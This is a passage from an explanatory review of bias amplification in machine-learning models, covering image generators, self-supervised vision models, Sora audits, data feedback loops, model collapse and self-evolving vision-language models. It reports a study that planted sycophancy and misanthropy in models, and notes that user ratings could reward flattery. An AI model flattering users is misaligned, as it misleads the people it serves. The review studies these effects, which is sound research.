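Image generators bring in a third cause, which is that people write prompts differently from captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could study it because both Stable Diffusion and its training data, drawn from LAION-5B, were public. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then used software to classify the faces in these images, and in training images whose captions named the job, as male or female. For each occupation they calculated

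A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across all occupations and prompts the average was 12.57 points, which looks like serious amplification.

Captions mention gender mostly when it is unexpected. For female mechanics, 68% of captions contained a gender word such as "female", compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts used to generate images contained no gender words. Among engineer photos whose captions also had none, women made up 10%, the same share as in the generated images.

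Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts.

| What they compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Prompts with all captions naming the job | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that have no gender words | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts with similar captions that have no gender words | 4.35 |
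| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions used as prompts, no gender words | 2.05 |

Choosing better-matched captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and using the captions as prompts removed nearly all of it. The 0.68 figure slightly understates the model's own contribution, because some captions specify gender. When a caption specifies a "female mechanic", the model draws a woman 98% of the time, which shows that it follows instructions but reveals little about which gender it draws by default. The 2.05 figure is a better estimate of the amplification the model adds by itself, which is small but too large to be chance.

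Prompt wording explains part of the remaining amplification. With matched captions, "A photo of the face of" an occupation gave 1.11 points of amplification and "A portrait photo of" gave 8.72. Portrait photos of an attorney usually showed a man, while images of an attorney at work usually showed a woman. Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with part of CLIP, whose training data are private, so any bias that CLIP contributes can't be separated from the rest. The averages exclude occupations that leaned male in the data and female in the output, or the reverse, because those biases were neither amplified nor dampened.

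Whether the mismatch should count as amplification differs for users and developers. A user who types "an engineer" gets a smaller share of women than appears in LAION's photos of engineers, whatever the cause. For a developer, the cause matters a lot. The model seems to have learned correctly that "engineer" without a gender word usually accompanies a picture of a man, so the flaw is in how people caption photos. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. Developers who use models to write captions, as NVIDIA does for video, may already have unintentionally reduced or increased the mismatch.

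### Does learning without labels avoid bias?

Labels are an obvious way for human prejudice to enter a model, and self-supervised learning doesn't use them. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) tested whether training without labels reduces bias in two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, which had learned from ImageNet photos alone. The test was adapted from one in psychology that measures how quickly people pair, for example, men with careers and women with families.

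A model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar lists mean that the model treats the images as alike. For each picture of a man or a woman, the test calculates

s = average similarity to career images − average similarity to family images

The size of the bias is then the gap between the groups, in units of the spread:

d = (mean s for men − mean s for women) ÷ standard deviation of s over everyone

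By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the test on careers and families, d was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2. At least one of the models matched the human bias in 8 of 15 tests, including the test for associating Black people with weapons and white people with tools.

Some of the evidence is weak. The weapons test used six or seven pictures per category. Steed and Caliskan treated a result as significant if chance would produce it up to one time in ten, so about three of their 30 tests (15 on each model) could be flukes. The general test of whether the models associated white people with pleasant images and Black people with unpleasant ones showed no such association, but with such small samples this is weak evidence that the bias is absent.

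In *A study on the distribution of social biases*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran 39 such tests on untrained networks and on 11 self-supervised models that shared a network design and were trained on ImageNet. The untrained networks showed many "biases" too. When the team scrambled the pixels in one set of pictures, leaving only the mix of colours and brightness, 11 of the 13 biases they checked remained. This is probably because pictures of pleasant things tend to be brighter, and so do pictures of light-skinned people. That casts doubt on one of Steed and Caliskan's most striking results, a d of 1.26 for skin tone in iGPT. Brightness is a less obvious explanation for the link between men and offices.

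The models were all trained on the same photos but differed in bias, so how much of a dataset's bias a model learns must depend partly on its training task. At a strict threshold, a model trained to predict how far each photo had been rotated showed no biases in its final layer. The contrastive models, which learn to treat altered copies of a photo as alike and other photos as different, showed between 8 and 12. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that pulling similar images together also strengthens accidental resemblances, such as those between a group and its usual surroundings. Accuracy didn't explain the pattern, since one of the least accurate models was among the most biased.

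In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), Goyal, Duval and colleagues at Meta reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They trained a model called SEER on a billion unlabelled, randomly chosen public Instagram images from outside the EU. In their main test, the model finds the face in a database that is nearest to a given person's face, and the answer counts as correct if the two people have the same gender.

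| Model | Training images | Labels? | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | Yes | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised (SwAV) | ImageNet | No | 62.1% | 93.0% |
| SEER, same network | Instagram | No | 86.7% | 96.1% |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | Instagram | No | 93.9% | 95.8% |

In the two ImageNet rows, dropping the labels widened the gap between men and women from 24 points to 31. The gap shrank to 9 points when the training images changed, and to 2 when the model also grew. SEER was trained on far more photos, and more varied ones. Many of its photos show people, whereas ImageNet's are mostly of objects. Goyal and colleagues credit the variety, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the number of faces.

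Labels did seem to matter in another test. After extra training to name things, the supervised model labelled 6% of lighter-skinned women as animals such as apes or pigs. The self-supervised ImageNet model and SEER almost never did this. But the large SEER model gave labels such as "face" or "people" to about 90% of women and under 60% of men, a wider gap than the supervised model had.

Results on household objects from around the world were also mixed. In relative terms, SEER's accuracy improved by 24% for low-income homes and 11% for high-income ones, but the gap between them narrowed only from 29.6 to 26.9 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues ask developers not to treat the results as approval for any particular use.

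These studies mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. Steed and Caliskan measured which groups a model associates with which ideas. Goyal and colleagues mostly measured whether a model works as well for one group as for another. A model can recognise women's faces perfectly and still associate women with kitchens. Recognising gender well might make such associations easier to learn, given what Hall's team found about easy cues, but the SEER study didn't include an association test. None of these studies measured amplification, because none applied the same test to both the training images and the model. They agree that a model trained on ImageNet without labels can still be biased.

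### Newer measurements

Outsiders can now audit commercial video generators, but they can't see the training data. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's Sora often paired men and women with stereotypical jobs and behaviour. In a larger audit, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), Sun, Saxon and colleagues made 3,660 short videos and extended the image association test to them. Each category had 30 videos, mostly of single faces or objects on plain backgrounds.

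Sora's videos of white people were closer to its videos of pleasant things than its videos of Black people were (d = 1.13), and its videos of women were closer than its videos of men (d = 1.07). The test uses the same kind of comparison that found biases in untrained networks, so brightness could account for some of the racial result. The team's scores agreed well with people's ratings of how pleasant ten kinds of image were (a correlation of 0.91), but this check wouldn't reveal an effect of brightness if pleasant things tend to be brighter.

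Across 17 occupations, Sora's videos leaned more strongly male when men made up more of the real US workforce, with a correlation of 0.93. For race, the correlation was 0.83. Sun and colleagues conclude that the bias largely reflects real disparities. They may be right, but a correlation can't distinguish reproduction from amplification. If Sora showed every job that is 60% male as 90% male, and every job that is 40% male as 10% male, the correlation would be perfect. The study also uses the workforce as its baseline, and Sora's training videos may differ from it. With open models, researchers can compare the output with the training data, and some base video models have leaned male even though their training clips leaned slightly female.

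The team then added an instruction to avoid bias to each prompt, and the videos showed more women and Black people in every job. This reduced the skew in jobs where white men had dominated, but increased it for janitors and postal workers, whom Sora already associated with Black people.

Models that answer questions about videos have biases too, and how they rank depends heavily on the test. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 23 such models, most of them since superseded. GPT-4o came 21st on tests of stereotypes absorbed from training data, but 3rd on tests of fairness as a video unfolds or when a loaded question accompanies it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL ranked above the 72-billion one on both sets of tests. Ranks don't show how far apart the models were, but these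 results don't support the hope that making models larger will be enough to remove bias.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim about bias in language models, which is that they amplify human bias and that newer models are often worse. The paper is a commentary that draws on other people's experiments and some of the writers' own. One experiment it describes gave models the same content in African American English and in standard English. Several models were more likely to assign the African American English speakers to low-status jobs and to sentence them to death, although the same models described African Americans positively when asked directly. The commentary argues that later training teaches models to give the unbiased answer but leaves the association in place.

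The evidence that models are more biased than people is stronger than the evidence that they are more biased than their training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five works for the claim that models exaggerate the bias of their training data and the people who produced it. They describe two of these as comparisons with human data. A third, on image generators, uses real-world statistics, according to Seshadri and colleagues. The distinction matters because web text can be worse than the people it describes. Much of the African American Language in C4, for instance, was poor imitation or marketing. A model could reproduce such text faithfully and still be more prejudiced than most people would admit to being.

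The commentary also mentions biases that models neither reproduce nor exaggerate from their training data. In one experiment, models choosing between candidates came to favour some invented social groups over others, although the groups were equally able. The training data couldn't have contained a prejudice about groups that didn't exist, so cleaner data wouldn't have prevented the bias.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also expect biases to compound as people absorb a model's preferences and their decisions feed into the next model. This claim is about repeated rounds of training, so it needs separate evidence. They want companies to give researchers copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, which would show whether a bias was already there after pretraining or appeared later.

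## What happens when models train repeatedly on their own labels and outputs

In a data feedback loop, a model's outputs become training data for later models, which can happen by accident. For example, a photo app suggests tags, some users accept them and post the photos, and a crawler later collects those photos to train the app's next version. If the first version tags some female doctors as nurses, the next version learns from those tags as if people had written them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that researchers at Google feared a similar loop in machine translation and began to watermark their system's output to reduce the risk.

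If each version of a model slightly exaggerates the skew in its data, the exaggerations could add up over many rounds of training. The total effect depends mainly on how the model picks its answers and how much new human data each round includes.

### Nurses and doctors

Taori and Hashimoto describe the loop in four steps:

1. People label a first set of items, and a developer trains a model on them.
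2. People post *m* new items with their own labels and *k* new items with the model's labels.
3. The developer adds all of these to the old data and trains a new model on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new model.

The paper's example is a set of photos of women in healthcare who could be either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the picture to show which. People have labelled twice as many of them "nurse" as "doctor". Suppose the dataset starts with 3,000 such photos, and each round adds 1,000 labelled by people and 1,000 labelled by the model.

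A model that always picks the more likely label tags every new photo it labels "nurse". In the first round, people add about 667 nurse labels and the model adds 1,000, bringing the total to about 3,667 of 5,000 photos, or 73.3%. After the second round, the share is 76.2%. In every new batch, 83.3% of the labels are "nurse", so the share in the whole dataset rises towards that figure but never passes it.

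If a model labels a random two thirds of each round's 1,000 photos "nurse", matching the share already in the dataset, it adds about 667 nurse labels and the share stays at 66.7%.

Both models have learned the same odds, but the one that amplifies the skew is more accurate. It labels two thirds of the photos correctly, while the sampling model labels only five ninths correctly (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). A developer who chose between them on accuracy alone would pick the one that distorts the next dataset.

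### Why the skew can stop growing

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the skew can grow, based on a property they call consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated with error δ if the skew in its models' labels differs on average from the skew in their training data by at most δ, whatever labels the training data carry. Calibration usually means something different, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The model that tags everyone a nurse may correctly estimate the probability as two in three, yet the skew in its labels differs from the skew in its data by 33.3 points. For the sampling model, δ is close to zero.

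The theorem states that, however many rounds pass, the skew in the model's labels stays within

(m + k) ÷ m × δ

of the skew in the original human data. If δ is 2 points and people supply half of the new labels, the limit is 4 points. If people supply a fifth, it is 10 points. If they supply none, there is no limit at all.

A short argument shows why. Suppose that the dataset has drifted from the human level by no more than (k/m) × δ, which is true at the start because it hasn't drifted at all. A model trained on it can add at most δ, so its labels are off by at most (k/m) × δ + δ, which equals (m + k)/m × δ. In the next batch only *k* of the *m* + *k* labels come from the model, and the human labels aren't off. Averaged over the batch, the error is therefore at most

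k/(m + k) × (m + k)/m × δ = (k/m) × δ

This is the maximum drift assumed at the start of the argument, so adding the batch can't push the dataset beyond it. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

The argument assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset, that new photos resemble the old ones, and that people keep labelling as before. The limit can be useless for a model that always picks the likelier label. In the nurse example, the share starts at 66.7% and the limit allows a rise of 66.7 percentage points, which would take it above 100%.

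### Three tests of the loop

Taori and Hashimoto first tested this feedback loop on small computer-generated images of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. Their classifier started with 50,000 images, and each of 90 rounds added 5,000 more. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, because the dataset kept growing.

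This classifier always picks its top label but does not behave like the one that predicts only nurses, perhaps because few of these photos are truly ambiguous. There is also some evidence that image classifiers trained until they fit their data almost exactly behave like samplers on ambiguous photos. It is as if each ambiguous photo got the label of the training photo it most resembles, so that over many photos the labels come out in roughly the proportions of the training data. Researchers have conjectured and observed this behaviour, but nobody has proved it in general.

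The second test used imSitu, the activity photos in which Zhao's team first measured amplification. In activities where women were 60% to 80% of the people, they made up 70% overall, but the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the predicted share reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Predictions for activities dominated by men also became more male. Because δ was about 20 points, the theorem gives no useful limit here. The first round of training, before the loop began, added 20 points, and the next 16 rounds added 5 to 7 in total.

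For the third test, they trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to finish sentences taken from the web, some of them toxic. The model wrote 80% of the new endings in each of 13 rounds. It chose its words either by nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more likely words, or by beam search, which looks for the most probable ending. The team tracked the share of endings that a classifier rated toxic and the average number of quotation marks, which increases when this model repeats itself.

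| Method | Toxic endings, first model | Toxic endings, last model | Quotation marks, first model | Quotation marks, last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Sampling kept both quotation marks and toxicity fairly steady. Beam search more than doubled the quotation marks, exceeding the theorem's limit. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the limit was based on an estimate of δ from the first model alone, and such an estimate can only be too low. Toxicity fell instead: 23% of the human sentences were toxic, the first model produced a smaller share, and training on endings generated with beam search reduced it further. A feedback loop pushes a skew in whichever direction the model already errs, which is sometimes the direction a developer wants.

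Taori and Hashimoto also tried to make beam search behave like sampling by training GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, which confirms their account of the cause. But the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts each word, rose from 32 to 599, an increase few developers would accept.

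### Who gains from pseudo-labels

A loop can also run inside a single training run, when a model that has only a few labelled examples keeps writing pseudo-labels for many unlabelled ones as it trains. Average accuracy usually goes up. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, asked which groups the improvement reaches, and measured it with a benefit ratio:

(accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy with the few labels alone) ÷ (accuracy if every example had a true label − accuracy with the few labels alone)

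If accuracy for a group starts at 70%, reaches 80% with pseudo-labels, and would reach 90% with true labels, the ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means the pseudo-labels made the model worse for that group.

Their explanation is that the extra examples help groups for which the starting model is accurate, because most of their pseudo-labels are right. When the model is poor for a group, many pseudo-labels are wrong, and training on them reinforces its mistakes. They derived a limit on the final error in which the largest source of inequality is the starting model's error rate for each group. A group ends up worse off when the wrong labels harm accuracy more than the extra examples improve it.

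On standard photo and text sets, classes that started with higher accuracy tended to gain more. In one run with few labels, accuracy on automobiles rose while accuracy on dogs fell below its starting level. The team then trained classifiers to spot toxic comments and looked at comments that mention Asian, Black, Latino or white people. They split the comments about each of these four populations into toxic and harmless, making eight groups.

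| Training data | Groups made worse, out of 8 | Spread of benefit ratios, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labelled comments, unbalanced | 3 | 19.3 |
| 400, with labelled comments balanced | 2 | 17.3 |
| 400, with all comments balanced | 1 | 15.3 |
| 800, with all comments balanced | 0 | 7.6 |

In the unbalanced run, the classifier got worse on three groups of comments, including harmless comments mentioning Black people and harmless comments mentioning Latinos. A classifier that gets worse on harmless comments flags more of them as toxic. But the affected groups changed between runs, and in the third row the only group with worse results was harmless comments about white people. With a few hundred labels, chance could easily explain which groups got worse. There is better evidence that the gains are uneven and that more true labels even them out.

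These results are about gaps in accuracy, not skewed associations. They still matter when a model trains on its own labels, because if the labels are less accurate for one group, the next round of training uses worse data for that group.

### Loops without new human data

In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, people supplied at least a fifth of the new data. Other researchers have used new data generated entirely by models. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model rewrote each article by continuing short passages from the original. They trained the next generation on the rewritten articles and repeated the process for ten generations. A classifier rated each article's political leaning.

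Before this training, GPT-2 produced right-leaning text 46.8% of the time. This rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and to 67.6% in the sixth generation, then levelled off. In one article, even the model trained on human text replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants", and by the fourth generation the article had become praise for Donald Trump's character.

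GPT-2 generated this text deterministically, choosing the most likely word each time, much like always answering "nurse". Wang and colleagues did this to make the experiment repeatable. Their result shows that a political skew can grow over successive generations, but may overstate the growth for a model that samples its words. The later figures also depend on a classifier trained on real journalism, although much of the text it rated was becoming repetitive and fragmented.

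In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of image models. Some chains trained each classifier on the previous one's labels, while others trained each image generator on the previous one's pictures and also used those pictures to train classifiers. With both kinds of chain running on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group vanished from the data. They found that such chains can produce unfairness even when the first dataset is balanced.

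They also describe a feedback effect that the theorem leaves out. If a service works badly for a group, its members may stop using it. Speakers whose accent a voice assistant keeps mishearing will record fewer commands, so the next version has even less of their speech to learn from. The model then changes who supplies the data as well as how the data are labelled, which breaks the theorem's assumption that new items resemble old ones.

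### Bias amplification and model collapse

Bias amplification and model collapse are different effects, though they are often confused in reports on AI training on AI output. Bias amplification pushes a skew in one direction. In model collapse, a chain of models trained on one another's output drifts away from the original data. Rare things disappear first, variety shrinks, and eventually quality falls.

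Collapse can happen even when every model samples perfectly. Suppose that one photo in 100 shows a midwife, and that each generation trains on 100 photos labelled by the one before. There is a 37% chance that a set of 100 contains no midwife. Once that happens, no later model is trained on the label, so none can produce it. In most chains of models, the share of midwives falls to zero, but the average across many chains stays at 1% because a few end up with far too many. Taori and Hashimoto's theorem is about the average, so it does not rule out this kind of loss.

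One of the two problems can also get worse while the other improves. Beam search, for example, made GPT-2 more repetitive but less toxic. Wang and colleagues found that political skew and falling text quality correlated with changes in different neurons (the small computing units in a network), which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they have separate causes. A remedy for one may therefore not fix the other. The first version of the Wang team's paper reported that keeping some real articles in the training data controlled both problems. In the revised version, this worked when training began with the balanced articles, but the political skew still grew when training began with centrist articles alone.

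Collapse is easy to miss because perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can improve while it happens. In the political experiment, perplexity fell from one generation to the next even as the text broke down, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

### What iterated learning predicts

A stronger claim, based on a theory from the study of how languages evolve, is that training a model repeatedly on its own outputs must amplify its biases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trace this claim to a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about iterated learning, in which each learner studies what the previous one produced. If the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they combine evidence with prior expectations according to the rules of probability, the chain of learners drifts towards those expectations, whatever data it began with.

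Suppose each learner starts with an estimate that 90% of healthcare workers are nurses, and this estimate carries as much weight as ten photos. The first learner trains on 100 photos, of which 66.7% are labelled "nurse", and its estimate becomes (9 + 66.7) ÷ 110, or 68.8%. It labels 100 photos at that rate for the next learner, whose estimate becomes 70.7%. Over many generations, the estimate approaches 90%. With 1,000 photos per generation, the first learner's estimate is only 66.9%, so larger datasets slow the drift towards 90% but don't prevent it.

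The argument assumes that every learner starts with the same expectations, learns only from its predecessor, and updates roughly as a Bayesian would. Ren and colleagues applied the result to language models in 2024, assuming that a model learning from examples in its prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Guo and colleagues call their extension to ordinary training a "structural correspondence", not a mathematical equivalence.

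If all the premises hold, the chain moves towards the learner's expectations, which may be more or less skewed than the data. If the learners in the example expected an even split, their first estimate would be 65.2%, and the loop would slowly remove the skew. The theory therefore implies that a loop amplifies the biases a model brings to its training and erases those that exist only in the data.

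Guo and colleagues tested this theory on two language models with 7 billion parameters each, over ten generations of 50,000 passages. It predicted that rare forms would vanish before common ones and that irregular forms would become regular, and both happened. It also predicted, less obviously, that sentence structure would match meaning more systematically at first and then less so. A score for this match rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping only the 70% of passages that a larger model rated most informative sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not.

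None of these measures concerns social groups. But a dialect that makes up a tiny share of the training text consists largely of rare forms. African American Language made up well under 1% of the web collections that Deas and colleagues examined, so it would be among the first things models lose if the same order of loss applies to dialects.

### When repeated training changes little

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against runaway amplification. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The researchers gave each starting model one of seven traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". Each model then produced training data for the next. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the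 researchers counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the starting model's in the fourth cycle or later.

One study tested three kinds of training. In the first, models learned from their predecessors' answers to users. In the second, they learned from free-form documents, which is closer to training on machine-written pages collected by a crawler. Both kinds restarted from the same original model in every cycle. Traits mostly persisted or faded, but they grew stronger in 12 of the 270 trials with documents.

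The exceptions depended on small details of the setup and on chance. The "lucky" trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but disappeared when it learned from 26. Roe and colleagues reran the case where it grew ten times with the same settings and the same first model, changing only the random numbers, and the trait never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten reruns. Amplification in these settings also tended to badly degrade the model, and the one with the strongest "lucky" trait ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

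The third kind, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. The team marked the latest model's answer as better than one from the original model or, in one variant, from the model just before the latest. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the last model, but the growth almost always disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original. In many of the continued runs, the answers stayed coherent, although sentences became very short.

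Every comparison in this set-up rewards the model for being less like an earlier model, so growth is unsurprising. In practice, users' ratings could have a similar effect if a company keeps updating one model on them, for example by favouring flattery. Developers who train with reward models face a similar problem.

These results fit iterated learning better than they might seem to. Under that theory, the planted traits should fade, because the original models lacked them and each cycle of the first two methods restarted from an original model. The traits should also fade more slowly with more data, and in one set of runs with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, the trait stayed roughly steady. GPT-2's lean to the right was different because the model already had it before the experiment began.

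The study's main gap is that a planted habit of talking about luck is weak evidence about a bias that a model absorbed from billions of pages and brings to every new round of training. None of the seven traits involves treating groups of people differently. The threshold could also hide slow growth. On a similar scale, the nurse share's rise from 66.7% to 76.2% would not have counted. The team used few training examples, 12 test questions per trait and two model families, and says that results may differ for large-scale pretraining.

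### A test on an existing bias

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then went through five rounds of writing new biographies and training on them. It wrote them either by continuing the first 30 tokens of real biographies or by imitating three examples. Some runs continued training the model from the previous round, while others restarted from the same model each round.

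In the test, the model read a real biography and chose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The team measured the gap between its accuracy for men and for women in each of 28 professions, then combined the gaps into one figure that gives large gaps more weight. This combined gap was 13.2 points after training on the human-written biographies.

| Further training | First round | Highest | Last round |
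|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies again | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Continued openings, weights kept | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued openings, restarted | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Imitated examples, weights kept | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Imitated examples, restarted | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Training on machine-written biographies widened the gender gap in all four runs, while training on additional human-written ones did not. Restarting the model, which had mostly worked for the planted traits, didn't prevent this. In the run where the model continued the openings of biographies and kept its weights, it was 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones at the start and 43 points better at the end.

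The figures give less support to the idea that bias keeps compounding. In the two restarted runs, about 84% and 50% of the highest rise came in the first round. In one run, bias peaked in the second round and then fell almost to its starting level, but by then the model scored about as well as random guessing on a test of general knowledge. Figures for single professions also vary widely between rounds. In the restarted run that continued openings, the gap for nurses went from 27 points to 8, then 49, then 12. The results come from one small model with no repeat runs reported, so differences of a few points could be noise.

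Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before general ability does. The early decline in fairness is well supported, since the gap widened in the first round, but their comparison run complicates the claim about general ability. The model's score on the general-knowledge test fell from 42 to 32 in the run that continued openings and kept its weights, and from 42 to 35 when it kept training on the human biographies. Most of that loss therefore seems to come from too much training on one narrow kind of text rather than from model collapse.

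### What new human data changes

New human data slows the feedback loop because the model's own labels then make up a smaller share of the training data. The effect on the nurse dataset is easy to calculate for a model that always picks the more likely label.

| Human share of new labels | Nurse share the dataset moves towards |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One fifth | 93.3% |
| Half | 83.3% |
| Four fifths | 73.3% |
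| All | 66.7% |

In the last row, where all the labels come from humans, the dataset never drifts, but a model that always picks the likelier label still tags every one of these photos "nurse". Human labels keep the model's errors out of the next dataset without changing how the model chooses its answers. A developer would also need to change that, for instance by sampling labels instead of always picking the likelier one.

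Human data also reduces the influence of a model's prior expectations. If half of the 100 photos in each generation of the Bayesian example carried human labels, the chain would settle at about 71% nurses instead of 90%. Human labels can restore categories that collapse has removed. For example, midwives reappear in the data as soon as people label some.

Researchers disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. Roe and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing real data with synthetic data prevented it, but *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Part of the disagreement is over what the term means. Guo and colleagues note that other researchers have counted eight definitions. Under one, a model has collapsed if it stops improving as its dataset grows, even if its output is still far from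 the gibberish that another definition requires.

Human data isn't necessarily less harmful than model output. In the sentence-completion test, the human endings were toxic more often than the model's, so adding new human text would have raised toxicity. Developers may also struggle to tell how much human data they have. The theorem assumes *m* and *k* are known, but when a crawler collects a tagged photo, developers can't tell whether the photo's owner typed the tag or accepted a suggestion. Watermarks identify model output only if the system that produced it adds them and they survive copying and editing.

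## Vision and video models that write and grade their own questions

A self-evolving model trains on questions and answers it writes itself, so it gets no new human labels once the loop starts. Developers like the idea because having people write questions about pictures is slow and expensive. However, a model that grades its own answers may mark its own stereotypes as correct.

### The loop for images

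*VisPlay*, by He, Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of one vision-language model. One copy, the questioner, writes questions about an image, and the other, the reasoner, answers them. Each training round updates the questioner first and then the reasoner.

While the questioner trains, the reasoner stays fixed and answers every question several times. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and its share of the answers, *c*, shows how sure the reasoner is. The questioner earns

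1 − |2c − 1|

minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0 when all of them do, so the questioner learns to write questions that divide the reasoner. "How many people are in this photo?" earns nothing if the reasoner always answers "three".

The questioner then stays fixed and writes a new batch. The software keeps only questions with *c* between 0.25 and 0.75, which removes the easiest questions and those with the most inconsistent answers. The reasoner answers each remaining question repeatedly, earning 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody compares the answers with anything a person wrote at any stage.

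The training set was 47,000 web images, including charts, medical scans, textbook pages and driving simulations. After three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on seven tests rose from 30.6 to 47.3, about the same as the 47.1 it reached with human-written questions and answers. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 40.4 to 48.6, below the 50.7 it reached with human data. A third model gained only 2.1 points.

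Roughly half of the smallest model's gain comes from one test of yes-or-no questions about visual illusions and similar traps, where its score rose from 33 to 91. Random guessing should get about half of these questions right, so the starting model may not have been answering in the expected form. That problem would be much easier to fix than a poor understanding of images.

*EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded reward instead of an all-or-nothing one. The model answers each question five times, and each answer gets a reward of *p*^0.7, where *p* is the share of the five answers that match it. If four answers are "12" and one is "15", each "12" gets 0.86 and the "15" gets 0.32. A small amount is then deducted for wordiness. The reward for writing the question is highest when the answers disagree moderately. After training on about 6,000 charts, diagrams and geometry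 figures, a 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.6 and 2.7 points on each of eight tests.

Both methods had smaller effects in a later comparison. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, applied them to three newer models, and average scores over ten tests changed by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. They were promoting a rival method, and newer models may have less to gain. Average scores also don't show how much the models' answers changed, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. If the answers barely changed, the loops can't have done much to the models' biases either.

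### The loop for video

A model can often answer a question about a video without watching it. If the question is what a cook does after chopping an onion, the guess "fries it" will usually be right. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) designed the loop in *Video-Zero* around this problem. Their questioner first picks a stretch of video that contains some evidence, then writes a question about it and a proposed answer.

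The questioner gets a higher reward for questions that the other copy, called the solver, answers differently across attempts, and for evidence that is short and eventful. It also gets a higher reward when the video makes the solver more likely to give the questioner's proposed answer. The software measures this by having the solver answer with and without the video and comparing how often it gives that answer. If the solver gives it seven times in ten with the video and six times in ten without, the question scores only 0.1 on this measure.

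To label a question, the solver answers it ten times, each time also stating when in the video the evidence appears. The most frequent answer becomes the label if it gets between 30% and 80% of the votes, and the median start and end times given with that answer become the target times. In training, the solver earns a reward only if it gives the majority answer, and that reward can increase by up to half if it also points to the target times.

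Zhang's team ran five rounds on just 600 videos. On one test of locating events, the average overlap between the predicted and true time spans rose from 16.9% to 29.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Gains were smaller on tests that don't require times. For example, the score on questions about long videos rose from 57.7 to 59.6. The improved scores are the best from any of the five rounds, and the best round differs between tests, so they somewhat overstate the gains. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly gained less.

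### The argument that the loop strengthens bias

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On an ambiguous scene, the starting model leans towards one answer.
2. The loop rewards answers that agree with the model's other answers.
3. No outside fact corrects the answer.
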